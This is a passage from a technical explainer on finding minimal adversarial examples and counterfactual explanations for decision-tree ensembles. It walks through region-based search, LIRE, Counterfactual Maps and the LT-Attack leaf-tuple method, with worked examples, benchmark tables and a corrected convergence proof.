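Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters on real boosted models. Their features are continuous and their search moves from an adversarial example towards the victim input, but the obstacle is the same. On MNIST digits, a search that changed one feature at a time stopped at an average L2 distance of 0.229, while one that changed the leaf reached in one tree at a time got to 0.081. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the distances were 0.181 and 0.080. On the HIGGS physics data they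 were much closer, at 0.011 and 0.008. The single-feature search was much faster, taking 0.07 seconds per MNIST image compared with 2.4 seconds for the other.

### One flip against a single tree

An attacker sometimes needs to flip only one feature. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested single-flip attacks on small individual decision trees. A Rashomon set contains all models that perform almost as well as the best one. Hsu and colleagues computed the set for sparse trees with a depth budget of 4 on three datasets: COMPAS (re-arrest within two years), a dataset of credit defaults, and FICO (loan repayment). They made every feature binary and attacked each tree separately, allowing one flip per row of data.

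On the credit data, the attack had no effect on one tree. It lowered the accuracy of every other tree on all three datasets by at least 60 percentage points.

The structure of small trees explains much of this. Training penalises each extra leaf, so a split is rarely worth keeping if both its leaves predict the same class. When a split leads directly to two leaves, they therefore usually predict opposite classes, and flipping the feature tested there moves the input from one leaf to the other.

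Hsu and colleagues prove a related result for rule lists, which are trees that grow on one side only ("if A, predict 0; otherwise, if B, predict 1; otherwise ..."). If each rule tests one feature and the list's opening rule predicts 0, one flip can trigger that rule for any positive row that reaches the first rule that predicts 1. For a negative row that gets that far, one flip can trigger the rule that predicts 1. The error rate therefore rises by at least the share of all rows that are positive and get that far. If half the rows are positive and a fifth of those stop at an earlier rule, one flip per row adds at least 40 percentage points of error.

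Flipping one feature in these datasets may be a large or even impossible change to the original record. For example, a person's age might become the binary features "at most 25" and "at most 30". Both are true for a 22-year-old, and flipping only the second produces a record of someone who is at most 25 but over 30, which a budget of one flip allows.

The result also does not carry over directly to large ensembles. Moving to a leaf of the other class changes a single tree's decision, but only one term of an ensemble's sum. If 1,000 voting trees split 600 to 400, the attacker has to change the votes of 101 trees, and flipping a feature can affect only the trees that test it on the input's current path. Hsu and colleagues attacked each tree separately, so a flip that changes one tree's decision may not affect another's.

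They also looked for changes that fool several trees at once, targeting up to ten trees chosen to disagree with one another. The attack became weaker against each tree as the number of targets grew. Fooling several trees at once is harder than attacking an ensemble, where the attacker has to change the total score and can leave the outputs of many trees unchanged.

A majority vote gives less protection when the trees tend to fail together. Hsu and colleagues show that if a perturbation fools each of k models with probability at most p < ½, and the failures are independent, it fools the majority with probability at most (2√(p(1−p)))ᵏ. For 101 models and p = 0.3, that is about 0.015%. If the failures have pairwise correlations of up to 0.2, their bound rises to 52%, which guarantees little. Trees trained on the same data tend to share weaknesses, and an attacker who can read the whole ensemble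 will look for changes that exploit them.

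## Searching regions that contain training points

Checking every leaf's box finds the exact answer for a single decision tree with very little work, because a tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves. An early attack on single trees, from Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow's *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), was nevertheless a heuristic. It starts at the leaf that x0 reaches, moves up to its parent, and looks for a leaf of another class on the other side of that node. If there is none, it moves up another level and looks again. Once it finds a leaf, the attack changes the features of x0 that fail a test on the path to that leaf.

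Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not designed to keep the change small. On MNIST digits, the average change was only 1.05% by L1 distance, but a smaller change may have been enough to cause misclassification.

Two leaves can be neighbours in the tree and still be far apart in the input space. Tree 3 of the example ensemble gives −1 if a ≤ 7 and b ≤ 3, and +2 otherwise. It tests a first, so the leaf next to T is U, and the heuristic raises b past 3. This is a change of 1, the smallest possible for this tree. A tree that tested b first could compute the same function, but the leaf next to T would be the one with a > 7, and the heuristic would make a change of 5.

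Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, compared the heuristic with an exact search on nine datasets. They scaled the features from 0 to 1, limited the trees to depth 5, and averaged the L∞ distance over 100 correctly classified test inputs. On the cancer data, the average distance was 0.459 for the heuristic and 0.255 for the exact search. Across the nine datasets, the heuristic's average was between 1.15 and 5 times the minimum. A black-box attack, which observes only the predicted classes, did better than the heuristic on eight of the nine. The heuristic tends to change few features, so L∞ may not suit it best, but checking every leaf gives the exact answer under any of the four distances.

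### Projecting onto every region

The exact search is a special case of what Yang and colleagues call the region-based attack. It works on any model whose input space splits into convex regions with a constant prediction in each. The attack projects x0 onto every region of another class, meaning that it finds the region's nearest point to x0, and returns the closest of these points. If P₁, P₂, ... are the regions, it computes

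min over all Pᵢ whose class differs from x0's of (min over z in Pᵢ of ‖x0 − z‖).

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the class of the closest training point, has one region per training point. A tree ensemble's regions are the boxes of its valid leaf tuples. Yang and colleagues solve each projection as a linear program for L1 and L∞, or a quadratic program for L2, because regions in general can have slanted sides. The boxes of ordinary trees have no slanted sides, so the attacker can project onto them one feature at a time without a solver.

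Each projection is fast, but an ensemble of T trees with L leaves each can have up to Lᵀ regions. Most of these are empty in practice, and Yang and colleagues left open whether a faster exact method could exploit this.

Even without the empty regions, there are too many to search. *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2023) counts the non-empty regions by adding one tree at a time and intersecting every region found so far with every leaf of the new tree. On the example ensemble, this gives two regions after the first tree, four after the second and eight after the third. On real forests, the count passed a million after a handful of trees.

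### Visiting only some of the regions

Yang and colleagues' approximate attack uses the training data to decide which regions to visit. It has four steps:

1. Find the training points nearest to x0 whose labels differ from x0's predicted class. For random forests, Yang and colleagues use 100 points.
2. Run each point through the trees to find its leaf tuple.
3. Project x0 onto the box of each tuple.
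4. Return the closest projection.

This replaces an exponential number of projections with at most 100. None of the boxes can be empty, because each contains a training point.

Suppose the example ensemble has two positive training points, (3, 8) and (9, 3). The point (3, 8) reaches PSU, whose box has a ≤ 4 and b > 6. Projecting x0 = (2, 2) onto this box leaves a unchanged and raises b just past 6, an L∞ distance of 4. The point (9, 3) reaches QRV, whose box requires a > 7, so the distance is 5. The attack returns the smaller distance, 4.

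This is better than using a training point as the adversarial example, since (3, 8) is 6 away from x0. But the minimum distance is 2, reached in QRU, so the optimality ratio is 2. The attack never searches QRU because no training point lies in it. Adding a training point anywhere in QRU, such as (5, 5), would let the attack find the optimum.

Limiting the number of training points can also make the attack miss the nearest box, because the nearest training point may lie in a different one. Suppose the positive training points are (2, 6.5) and (7, 6). The first is closer to x0, at a distance of 4.5 rather than 5, but it lies in PSU, whose box is 4 away. The second lies in a far corner of QRU, whose box is only 2 away. An attack that visited only the nearest point's region would return a distance of 4 instead of 2.

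### When the model disagrees with the label

Yang and colleagues argue that the approximate attack always returns a valid adversarial example, because every region it visits contains a training point whose label differs from x0's predicted class. This doesn't follow for forests, because a region's class depends on the leaf values, and a model can misclassify its own training points.

For example, suppose the training data also contain (5, 2) with a positive label. This point reaches QRT, where the score is −1, so the model classifies it as negative. Projecting x0 onto that box gives a distance of 2, less than the 4 and 5 for the other two points, so the attack would return this projection even though it is still in x0's original class. A positive label on (1, 1) would be worse, because that point shares x0's box and the attack would return x0 unchanged at a distance of 0.

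Many training points can lie in a region whose predicted class differs from their label. Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest on the HIGGS physics data that classified only 70.2% of test cases correctly. Its accuracy on the training data was probably similar, because it had 10.5 million training cases and trees of depth 8. If so, about three in ten training points lie in such a region.

The fix is to select training points by the class the model gives them instead of by their labels. The attacker runs every training point through the model once, keeps those the model puts in a different class from x0, and takes the nearest 100. This also adds some regions where an attack succeeds, around points that are labelled with x0's class but that the model puts in the other class. Without this check, a reported distance may be smaller than r*, so it is not a reliable upper bound. The argument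 does hold for a nearest-neighbour classifier, where each region takes its class from its own training point.

### Results on random forests

Yang and colleagues tested the approximate attack on random forests with the same nine datasets, again averaging L∞ distances over 100 test inputs. The example run provided with their code uses a forest of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 5. They reduced the images to 25 features beforehand.

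| Dataset | Features | Training points | Black-box attack | Approximate region-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 14 | 490 | 0.364 | 0.446 |
| Cancer | 10 | 483 | 0.451 | 0.383 |
| Covtype | 54 | 2,000 | 0.233 | 0.214 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 568 | 0.181 | 0.184 |
| Fashion-MNIST, classes 0 and 6 | 25 | 12,000 | 0.206 | 0.188 |
| Fashion-MNIST, classes 3 and 5 | 25 | 12,000 | 0.188 | 0.246 |
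| Fourclass | 2 | 662 | 0.159 | 0.133 |
| Halfmoon | 2 | 2,000 | 0.182 | 0.149 |
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 25 | 13,007 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Yang and colleagues count five wins for the region-based attack and four for the black-box attack, although the two are tied on MNIST to three decimal places. The largest gap is on Fashion-MNIST classes 3 and 5, where the black-box attack's average distance was 24% smaller. The region-based attack therefore did only slightly better overall, even though it has access to the whole forest and its training data and the black-box attack does not. Exact attacks were too slow for these forests, so the optimality ratios are unknown.

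The approximation works much better on nearest-neighbour classifiers, where Yang and colleagues could compare it with the exact attack. On all nine datasets, its average distance was within 5% of the minimum. Every region of such a classifier contains a training point, so the approximation skips only the regions of more distant points, whereas in a forest it also skips every region that contains no training point.

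Defences are harder to test when the attack uses training data. Yang and colleagues propose adversarial pruning, which removes as few training points as possible so that the remaining points of different classes are at least a chosen distance apart, then trains the model on them. On Fashion-MNIST classes 0 and 6, pruning cut the training set from 12,000 points to 7,348. Across datasets, pruning increased the approximate attack's average distance on random forests by a factor of 1.04 to 3.59.

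Some of that growth could come from a weaker attack. If the attack also uses the pruned data, it loses the nearby points that would have led it to nearby regions. On single trees, Yang and colleagues used the exact attack and the factor was between 1.19 and 4.51, so those gains are certain. A fairer test on forests would run all the original points through the newly trained model and search the regions that contain them.

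### More features and more training data

The approximate attack gets worse as the number of features grows. To enter a training point's box, x0 has to meet every limit of the box, including limits from trees whose output doesn't affect whether the class changes. Under L∞, the feature that needs the largest change determines the distance.

Suppose each feature independently has a 1% chance of needing a change larger than 0.5. The chance that at least one feature needs such a change is 2% with two features, 22% with 25, and more than 99.9% with 784. Real features aren't independent, but the effect is large in practice. On a boosted model that used all 784 MNIST pixels, Zhang and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.983 for this attack, close to the maximum of 1.

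Adding trees has a similar effect. Each new tree can shrink the box around a training point further, which moves the projection closer to that point. The number of regions without training points also grows, and the optimum is more likely to lie in one of them.

More training data makes it more likely that a nearby region contains a point, but it also slows the attack. A simple implementation compares each victim input x0 with every training point. On HIGGS, which has 10.5 million points and 28 features, that is about 294 million feature comparisons per input, and Zhang and colleagues' runs took about 55 seconds per input.

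The attacker also needs the training data, which doesn't always come with access to the model's trees. But with the fix described above, any collection of realistic inputs will do, even without labels, because the model's predictions can be used as labels.

### LIRE

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada developed a closely related method, LIRE ("live region search"), for finding counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would give a desired outcome, such as the rise in salary that would get a loan approved. Finding one is mathematically the same problem as finding the nearest adversarial example.

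In LIRE, a region is live if it contains at least one point from the training, validation or test data. Before any search, LIRE runs all these points through the forest once and stores each live region's lower and upper limits on every feature, along with the class the forest assigns to it. Given an input, it computes the distance to every stored region of the target class and returns the nearest point in the closest region.

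This removes two of the weaknesses of the approximate region-based attack. The stored classes come from the forest, so LIRE's answers are always valid. LIRE also compares the boxes instead of first choosing the nearest training points, so with the points (2, 6.5) and (7, 6) it would find the optimum in QRU. With (3, 8) and (9, 3), it would still return 4, because QRU isn't live.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada compared LIRE with OCEAN, an exact solver based on mixed-integer programming, on random forests with fully grown trees, using ten inputs per dataset. With 100 trees, OCEAN finished within the 500-second limit per input on only three datasets under L2.

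| Dataset | Features | Live regions | LIRE's average L2 distance divided by the minimum | OCEAN's average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9 | 337 | 2.1 | 2.1 s |
| Climate simulations | 18 | 432 | 2.1 | 3.3 s |
| Spam e-mails | 57 | 3,211 | 11 | 75.5 s |

LIRE took less than a hundredth of a second per input on all three datasets. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada say its approximation is quite good on forests small enough for an exhaustive search, but degrades as trees are added. At 100 trees, the gap in the table is at least twofold. The result on spam is consistent with LIRE's expected weakness on data with many features, but three datasets with ten inputs each are weak evidence.

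Feature Tweak, an older heuristic, looks for changes that would move the input to a leaf of the target class in one of the trees. On the spam data, its changes were about half as large as LIRE's in L2 distance, but it took about 90 seconds per input. On MNIST, it never found a valid answer.

LIRE's main advantage is speed. It took 0.2 seconds on MNIST, with 55,000 live regions, and 1.3 seconds on a forest of 1,000 trees with 2,400 features. Its running time is also predictable, while OCEAN's times on the spam data had a standard deviation larger than their mean.

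Most of these boxes are small. On MNIST, each of the 55,000 data points had its own region. Projecting onto the box therefore often gains only a little over returning the nearest data point that the forest assigns to the target class. On seven of the eight datasets, this simpler search gave L2 distances only 9% to 41% larger than LIRE's. On the eighth, which has 2,400 features, the distance was more than five times as large with 1,000 trees.

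Staying near real data can make an explanation more useful, even when the answer is farther from the original input. In one of Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's examples, LIRE turns a handwritten 1 into a 4 by adding a horizontal stroke, while an answer closer to the original but outside the live regions looks less like a 4. This restriction is a drawback for measuring r*, because the nearest adversarial example may be quite unlike any real input.

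### Storing all the regions

For some forests, all the regions can be prepared in advance, including those without data. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) converts a forest into a set of labelled boxes that gives the same prediction everywhere. This set can be much smaller than the list of valid leaf tuples, because neighbouring regions of the same class can merge. In the example ensemble, PSU, QSU and QSV are all positive and merge into the box b > 6. PRT and PRU are negative and merge into the box a ≤ 4, b ≤ 6. Five boxes then cover the whole space instead of eight, and QRU is still one of them.

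Khouna and colleagues arrange the boxes of each class in a search tree that groups nearby boxes. The search skips any group whose boxes are all further from x0 than the closest box found so far. The answer is exact. For forests of 100 trees of depth 5, a search took from a few milliseconds to a few tens of milliseconds on average.

Their four datasets have between 8 and 17 features, and the number of boxes can still grow exponentially in the worst case. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada also argue that random forests this shallow are less accurate than fully grown ones. The trees in their spam forest had an average depth of about 32.

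## Leaf tuple search

An attack that searches only boxes containing data misses the nearest adversarial example whenever that example lies in an empty box. LT-Attack (leaf tuple attack), by Zhang and colleagues, finds boxes from the trees alone. It needs the model and one adversarial example, which can be far from x0. At each step, it changes the leaf of one tree to get a tuple that is still adversarial and closer to x0. It stops when no such change remains.

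LT-Attack starts in the other class and stays there, so an attacker can stop it at any point and still have a valid adversarial example, whereas Kantchelian and colleagues' coordinate descent starts at x0 and may never reach the other class. LT-Attack also cannot cycle, because every move reduces the distance to x0 and the number of leaf tuples is finite.

### The neighbourhood

A tuple's distance from x0 is the distance from x0 to the nearest point of its box. The Hamming distance between two tuples measures something else, the number of trees in which their leaves differ. QRV and QRU are at Hamming distance 1 because they differ only in tree 3. The neighbourhood of a tuple C contains every valid tuple at Hamming distance 1 from it:

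N(C) = {C′ : C′ is valid and differs from C in exactly one tree}.

The search repeats four steps:

1. Find the point of the current tuple's box that is nearest to x0.
2. List the neighbours that could be closer to x0.
3. Discard those whose score puts them in x0's class.
4. Move to the closest remaining neighbour if it is closer than the current tuple. Otherwise, stop and return the current nearest point.

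A single move can go far in the input space, because a new leaf can change the limits on several features at once and by any amount.

The definition extends to tuples that differ in two or more trees. A wider neighbourhood contains more improvements but takes much longer to search. An ensemble of 400 trees has 79,800 pairs of trees to consider. Zhang and colleagues use Hamming distance 1 in their attack.

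Only the leaves' boxes matter to this search, so two trees that test features in different orders but have the same boxes and leaf values give the same neighbours. In Papernot and colleagues' heuristic for single trees, the order of the tests can affect the result.

### Which trees to check

Replacing the leaf of some trees cannot bring the tuple's region closer to the original input. In the example ensemble, the point of QRV nearest to x0 = (2, 2) is just past (7, 2), because leaf V of tree 3 requires a > 7. Leaf Q of tree 1 requires only a > 4, and leaf R of tree 2 allows any b up to 6, so replacing either would leave the requirement a > 7 in place.

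Zhang and colleagues call tree 3 a bound tree of QRV. In general, a tree is a bound tree if the nearest point lies on the edge of its current leaf's box for at least one feature. They prove that every neighbour closer to x0 than the current tuple differs from it in a bound tree, so the search can ignore neighbours that differ only in other trees.

To see why, let x′ be the point of the current box nearest to x0, and x₁ the nearest point of a closer neighbour's box. Some feature a must change less in x₁ than in x′, or x₁ could not be closer under L1, L2 or L∞. The value of a in x0 must lie outside the current box's interval, because otherwise x′ would leave a unchanged and x₁ could not change it less. So x′ has a at the end of the interval nearer to x0, and some tree's leaf sets that end. If the neighbour kept this leaf, every point in its box would obey the same limit, and x₁ could not change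 a less than x′ does. The neighbour must therefore have changed the leaf of that tree, which is a bound tree.

The proof uses only one property of the distance: it cannot fall unless the change to at least one feature shrinks. L0 and distances that weight changes to some features more heavily than others also have this property, so an attacker could run the same search with them. Zhang and colleagues tested only L1, L2 and L∞.

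If no two trees share a threshold, each feature has at most one bound tree. A feature already back at its value in x0 normally has none, so the list of bound trees tends to be short when most features no longer need to change.

### The search on the example ensemble

Suppose the search starts from (9, 1). This input reaches leaves Q, R and V, with a score of 1 − 1 + 2 = +2.

| Current tuple | Nearest point | L∞ distance | Bound trees | Neighbours in those trees, with score and L∞ distance |
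|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRV | (7, 2) | 5 | 3 | QRT (−1, 2), QRU (+2, 2) |
| QRU | (4, 3) | 2 | 1 and 3 | PRU (−1, 1), QRT (−1, 2), QRV (+2, 5) |

At QRV, the search keeps leaves Q and R of trees 1 and 2, which together require a > 4 and b ≤ 6. Leaves T and U of tree 3 both overlap this region. The search discards QRT because its score is negative and moves to QRU, which lowers the distance from 5 to 2.

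Changing this one leaf moves the limits on both features. The lower limit on a falls from 7 to 4, which is set by leaf Q, and b gets a lower limit of 3. A search that moves one feature at a time stays at 5. Lowering a to 7 leads to QRT, which is in x0's class, and raising b past 6 leads to QSV, which is no closer. Raising b just past 3 would make QRU reachable, but the input would still be in QRV, so the search would measure no benefit from that step.

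No neighbour of QRU is both adversarial and closer, so the search stops there, at the optimal distance of 2. It follows the same path under L1, where the distance falls from 5 to 3, and under L2, where it falls from 5 to 2.24.

### A path with several moves

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the search with another model of three trees and two features, each ranging from 0 to 25. The victim input (23, 23) is in the positive class, so the attack needs a negative score. The search makes four moves under L1.

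| Nearest point | Tree changed | Score | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | none (start) | −18 | 41 |
| (10, 10) | 1 | −3 | 26 |
| (5, 20) | 2 | −1 | 21 |
| (5, 23) | 3 | −3 | 18 |
| (20, 23) | 2 | −1 | 3 |

The last point is optimal. Moving from (10, 10) to (5, 20) takes the first feature 5 further from the victim input but brings the second 10 closer. An attack that follows the decision boundary would have to pass through (5, 10), where the L1 distance is 31, so it stays at (10, 10) if it accepts only improvements.

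The distance metric affects which moves the search accepts. Under L∞, (10, 10) is 13 away and (5, 20) is 18 away, so the search stops at (10, 10), even though (20, 23) is only 3 away.

### Finding the neighbours quickly

To list the alternatives for a bound tree, the search needs the region where every other tree stays in its current leaf. Intersecting hundreds of boxes from scratch for every bound tree would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues store the boxes of the current leaves and keep two sorted lists for each feature, one of the boxes' lower ends and one of their upper ends. The largest lower end and the smallest upper end are the limits of the tuple's box for that feature.

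At QRV, the lower ends on a are 7 from V and 4 from Q. The only upper end inside the feature's range is b ≤ 6, from R. Tree 3 is the bound tree because its leaf, V, has the largest lower end on a. Removing V's box makes 4 the largest, which immediately gives the region a > 4, b ≤ 6.

The search then goes down tree 3 from the root and follows a branch only if its box overlaps this region. Every leaf it reaches, apart from the current one, gives a valid neighbour, because some input in the region reaches that leaf while every other tree keeps its current leaf. The search therefore does not need to verify neighbours by running inputs through the whole ensemble. Every branch it follows also leads to at least one leaf whose box overlaps the region.

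Scoring a neighbour takes one subtraction and one addition. Changing V to T, for instance, takes the score from +2 to 2 − 2 − 1 = −1. Updating the distance is also quick, because a move can change only the features that the old or new leaf restricts. A leaf at depth D restricts at most D features, so on MNIST, with trees of depth 8, a move affects the limits on at most 16 of the 784 pixels.

Zhang and colleagues give the following costs, where K is the number of trees, d the number of features and D the depth.

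| Operation | How often | Time proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| Build the sorted lists | Once per search | KD log K |
| Find the bound trees | Once per step | d log K |
| Remove a tree's box from the lists | Once per bound tree | D log K |
| List a tree's alternative leaves | Once per bound tree | At most 2^D |
| Update the score | Once per neighbour | Constant |
| Update the distance | Once per adversarial neighbour | D |
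| Put the new leaf's box in the lists | Once per move | D log K |

The only exponential term, 2^D, is the number of leaves in a complete tree of depth D. The search usually visits far fewer leaves because most branches do not overlap the region left by the other trees.

### How many tuples a step examines

The number of neighbours in a bound tree depends on how many of its thresholds fall inside the region left by the other trees. If k of them do, they cut the region into at most 2^k pieces. The tree has at most 2^D leaves, and one of the pieces belongs to the current leaf, so the tree has at most 2^min(k, D) − 1 neighbours. At QRV, both of tree 3's thresholds fall inside the region, so the limit is 3, but the tree has only 2 neighbours. At QRU, tree 1's only threshold falls inside the region, so the limit is 1, and the tree has 1 neighbour.

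In a large ensemble, the region is an intersection of hundreds of boxes, so it tends to be small and few thresholds cross it. Zhang and colleagues measured the averages below on boosted models, using 500 test inputs per dataset and leaving out the full attack's random escape steps.

| Dataset | Features | Trees | Depth | Bound trees | Tuples examined per step | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
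| Breast cancer | 10 | 4 | 6 | 3.2 | 9.2 | 2.1 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 20 | 5 | 6.1 | 10.6 | 6.3 |
| HIGGS | 28 | 300 | 8 | 13.5 | 24.0 | 107.1 |
| Forest cover types | 54 | 160 | 8 | 30.8 | 39.2 | 36.7 |
| Web spam | 254 | 100 | 8 | 37.0 | 129.7 | 100.7 |
| MNIST, digits 2 and 6 | 784 | 1,000 | 4 | 374.2 | 256.5 | 121.7 |
| MNIST, all digits | 784 | 400 | 8 | 124.7 | 367.9 | 159.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 400 | 8 | 149.1 | 717.4 | 236.8 |

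On the full MNIST model, the search examines about 368 tuples per step and stops after about 159 steps, so it examines roughly 59,000 tuples from one starting point. The model has at most 256⁴⁰⁰ leaf tuples. The number of features seems to matter more than the number of trees. The HIGGS model has three-quarters as many trees as the MNIST model but only 28 features, and the search examines 24 tuples per step on it.

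The row for 2s and 6s unexpectedly has fewer tuples than bound trees. If all thresholds were different, every bound tree would add at least one neighbour, because crossing the threshold that sets the limit would change only that tree's leaf. The low count must come from thresholds that several trees share or from steps that end before the search has examined every bound tree.

Zhang and colleagues say that examining the neighbourhood takes about as much computation as running one input through the model. By their own formulas, this estimate is a little low. On MNIST, one input needs at most 400 × 8 = 3,200 tests, while each step of the search takes about 7,000 operations to find the bound trees and about 9,000 more to remove their boxes. This is still little computation compared with an attack that queries the model hundreds of times per step.

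### Two simpler neighbourhoods

To test their choice of neighbourhood, Zhang and colleagues compared their search with the two mentioned earlier, a narrower one that changes one feature at a time and a broader one that changes the leaf reached in one tree. They measured the average L2 distance and the time per input on boosted models, again over 500 test inputs and without the random escape steps.

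Starting from the nearest point x′, the narrower search moves one feature at a time just past the lower or upper end of the current box, which gives at most 2d candidates. When no two trees share a threshold, each candidate changes the leaf of only one tree, so every candidate is also in LT-Attack's neighbourhood. The search misses neighbours that require changing several features, such as QRU when starting from QRV.

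The broader search tries every leaf of every tree. For each leaf, it moves x′ into the leaf's box and runs the new input through the whole model, because the move may also change which leaves the input reaches in other trees. For K complete trees of depth D, one step takes time proportional to K · 2^D · KD, or about 330 million operations on the MNIST model.

| Search | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | HIGGS |
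|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 0.229 in 0.069 s | 0.181 in 0.061 s | 0.011 in 0.023 s |
| LT-Attack's neighbourhood | 0.108 in 0.105 s | 0.096 in 0.224 s | 0.009 in 0.031 s |
| Every leaf of every tree | 0.081 in 2.37 s | 0.080 in 3.93 s | 0.008 in 3.17 s |

LT-Attack is much closer to the broader search in distance and closer to the narrower one in time. On MNIST, it closes about four-fifths of the gap in distance between the two and takes only 50% longer than the narrower search. Its distances are still larger than the broader search's, by 33% on MNIST, 20% on Fashion-MNIST and 13% on HIGGS, but it is 23, 18 and 102 times faster, respectively. An attacker with a fixed amount of time could use the time saved to try more starting points.

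The speedup on MNIST is far smaller than the formulas suggest. They assume complete trees with 256 leaves each, so they probably overstate the work the broader search does in practice. The broader search may also need fewer steps, because one move can change many trees at once.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining difference in distance to LT-Attack searching a subset of the broader neighbourhood. It is a subset if the broader search moves x′ to the closest point in the new leaf's box, as they describe. From (7, 2) in QRV, the closest point of leaf U is just past b = 3 with a = 7, so the move reaches QRU.

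When a feature of x′ is outside the new leaf's limits, their pseudocode instead sets it as close to x0 as that leaf allows. For leaf U, it lowers a to 2, which puts the input in PRU, where the score is −1. None of the other leaves helps either, so on the example ensemble this version of the broader search stays at 5, while LT-Attack reaches 2.

When one neighbourhood contains another, a greedy search over the larger one is guaranteed only that its next move will be at least as good. After that move, the two searches can follow different paths, and the one with more choices can end up further from x0. The broader search did better on average on these three models, but it may not do better on every input.

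### What convergence guarantees

When the search stops, every neighbour of the final tuple that is closer to x0 is in x0's class. Zhang and colleagues prove that this also rules out some tuples that differ from the final one in several trees. No valid tuple made only of leaves from the final tuple and these closer neighbours is both adversarial and closer to x0 than the final tuple.

The proof is short because scores add up across trees. Take x0's class to be negative and let s > 0 be the score of the final tuple. Let C* be any other tuple made from the collected leaves, and let M be the set of trees in which C* and the final tuple differ. For each tree t in M, let δₜ be the change in score from giving that tree alone its leaf in C*. This leaf comes from a closer neighbour, and the only neighbour that can contain it is the one that changes tree t alone. That neighbour is in x0's class, so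 s + δₜ ≤ 0, which means δₜ ≤ −s. Adding up the changes gives

score(C*) = s + Σ δₜ ≤ s − |M|s = (1 − |M|)s ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over the trees in M and |M| is their number, which is at least 1. So C* is in x0's class as well. The argument never uses the distance of C*, so it proves slightly more than the theorem states: none of these other tuples is adversarial at any distance.

In the example ensemble, the search stops at QRU with a score of +2. Under L1, PRU and QRT are both closer. Switching tree 1 to P or tree 3 to T lowers the score by 3. Making both changes gives PRT, whose score is 2 − 3 − 3 = −4.

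The published proof reaches the same conclusion by contradiction, but it contains a slip. It assumes that C* is adversarial and closer, then takes the tree whose change most favours the attacker. Changing that tree alone should give a closer adversarial neighbour, which the search would have found. However, the proof takes this tree from the whole ensemble, including trees where the two tuples share a leaf and the change is 0. If every real change lowers the attacker's score, the most favourable change is one of these zeros, which leaves the final tuple as it is, so there is no contradiction.

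Choosing the tree only from M fixes the proof. If every change in M lowers the score but all of them together leave it positive, then the change that lowers it least also leaves it positive when made alone. If some change doesn't lower the score, making only that change keeps the score positive. In both cases, changing one tree in M gives a closer adversarial neighbour, which contradicts the search having stopped.

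The theorem can cover a very large number of tuples. If 50 trees each have one leaf that gives a closer neighbour, there are 2⁵⁰ ways to choose which trees to change. But each of these changes alone would make the attack fail, so combinations of them were never promising.

The more promising combinations include one change that raises the attacker's score enough to offset the loss from another that brings the input closer. If the first change does not bring the input closer, its new leaf is not in the collection and the theorem does not apply. The theorem also does not cover leaves that are incompatible with the rest of the current tuple. In the paper's illustration under L∞, the search stops at (10, 10), at distance 13. The optimum at (20, 23) needs a leaf of tree 3 that requires the second feature to be above 20, but tree 2's current leaf requires it to be at most 10. No neighbour contains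 that leaf of tree 3, so the search can stop at more than four times the optimal distance without contradicting the theorem. The theorem sets no upper limit on the optimality ratio.

### Repeated thresholds

So far, each threshold has belonged to only one tree. In real ensembles, trees often share thresholds, especially on images, where each pixel has only 256 possible values. A search that changes one tree's leaf at a time can then get stuck.

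Suppose the example ensemble has a fourth tree that gives −1 if a ≤ 7 and +1 otherwise. At QRV, trees 3 and 4 both require a > 7. If the search removes only tree 3's box, tree 4 still requires a > 7, so neither T nor U overlaps the remaining region. Removing only tree 4's box also fails, because V still requires a > 7. The search would stop at a distance of 5, although changing tree 3 to U and tree 4 to its other leaf gives a score of +1 at a distance of 2.

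Zhang and colleagues therefore allow several trees to change in one move if they all change because the input crosses the same threshold. This rule is essential for yes-or-no features because every tree that tests such a feature uses effectively the same threshold, so flipping the feature affects every tree that tests it on the current path.

The convergence theorem assumes that each move changes one tree, but the same sum works for group moves that change separate sets of trees. If each group move on its own lowers the score to zero or below, making several of them together does too. The argument does not cover a tuple that includes only some of a group's leaf changes.

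### Ties and early stopping

Ties are common under L∞ because the distance depends only on the largest feature change. At (10, 10) in the paper's illustration, both features are 13 away from the victim input. Moving only one feature closer leaves the L∞ distance at 13, so a search based only on this distance would not count the move as progress. Ties also occur under L1, where moving one feature closer can exactly offset moving another farther away.

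Zhang and colleagues break ties with the L2 distance. They do not say whether this rule applies only when comparing candidates or also when deciding whether a candidate improves on the current tuple. Their example of the convergence theorem suggests that it applies to both. The example lists two neighbours of (10, 10) as closer under L∞, but both are still at an L∞ distance of 13 and are closer only under L2. With this rule, the search can bring the features closer one at a time and never returns to an earlier tuple. The proof about bound trees also holds, because a smaller L2 distance requires a smaller change to at least one feature.

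Early in the search, many moves would bring the input closer to x0, so examining every neighbour is often unnecessary. The search therefore sorts the features by how far they are from x0 and starts with the furthest. If it finds an improvement there, it makes that move without checking the other features, which is faster but can miss the best move. This suits L∞ well because the distance cannot fall unless the largest change shrinks.

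Early stopping does not weaken the convergence theorem. The search can end only after it finds no improvement on the first feature and then checks all the others, so its last step always covers the whole neighbourhood. Early stopping can still change which tuple the search ends at, because a different early move can change the moves that follow.

The published code may also suit L∞ better than L2. *Improving Adversarial Attacks on Decision Tree Ensembles* (Pigmans, 2024), a master's thesis that reran the attack, reports that some of the code's inner loops are built around L∞ and check afterwards that the results are valid under L2. A version written for L2 from the start might therefore find somewhat smaller L2 distances.

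### Models with more than two classes

A boosted model with several classes has a separate group of trees for each class and predicts the class whose group has the highest total. The search reduces these models to two classes, following Chen and colleagues, by keeping only the trees for x0's class and the starting example's class. The MNIST model has 200 trees for each of its ten digits, so the table above lists 400 trees for it.

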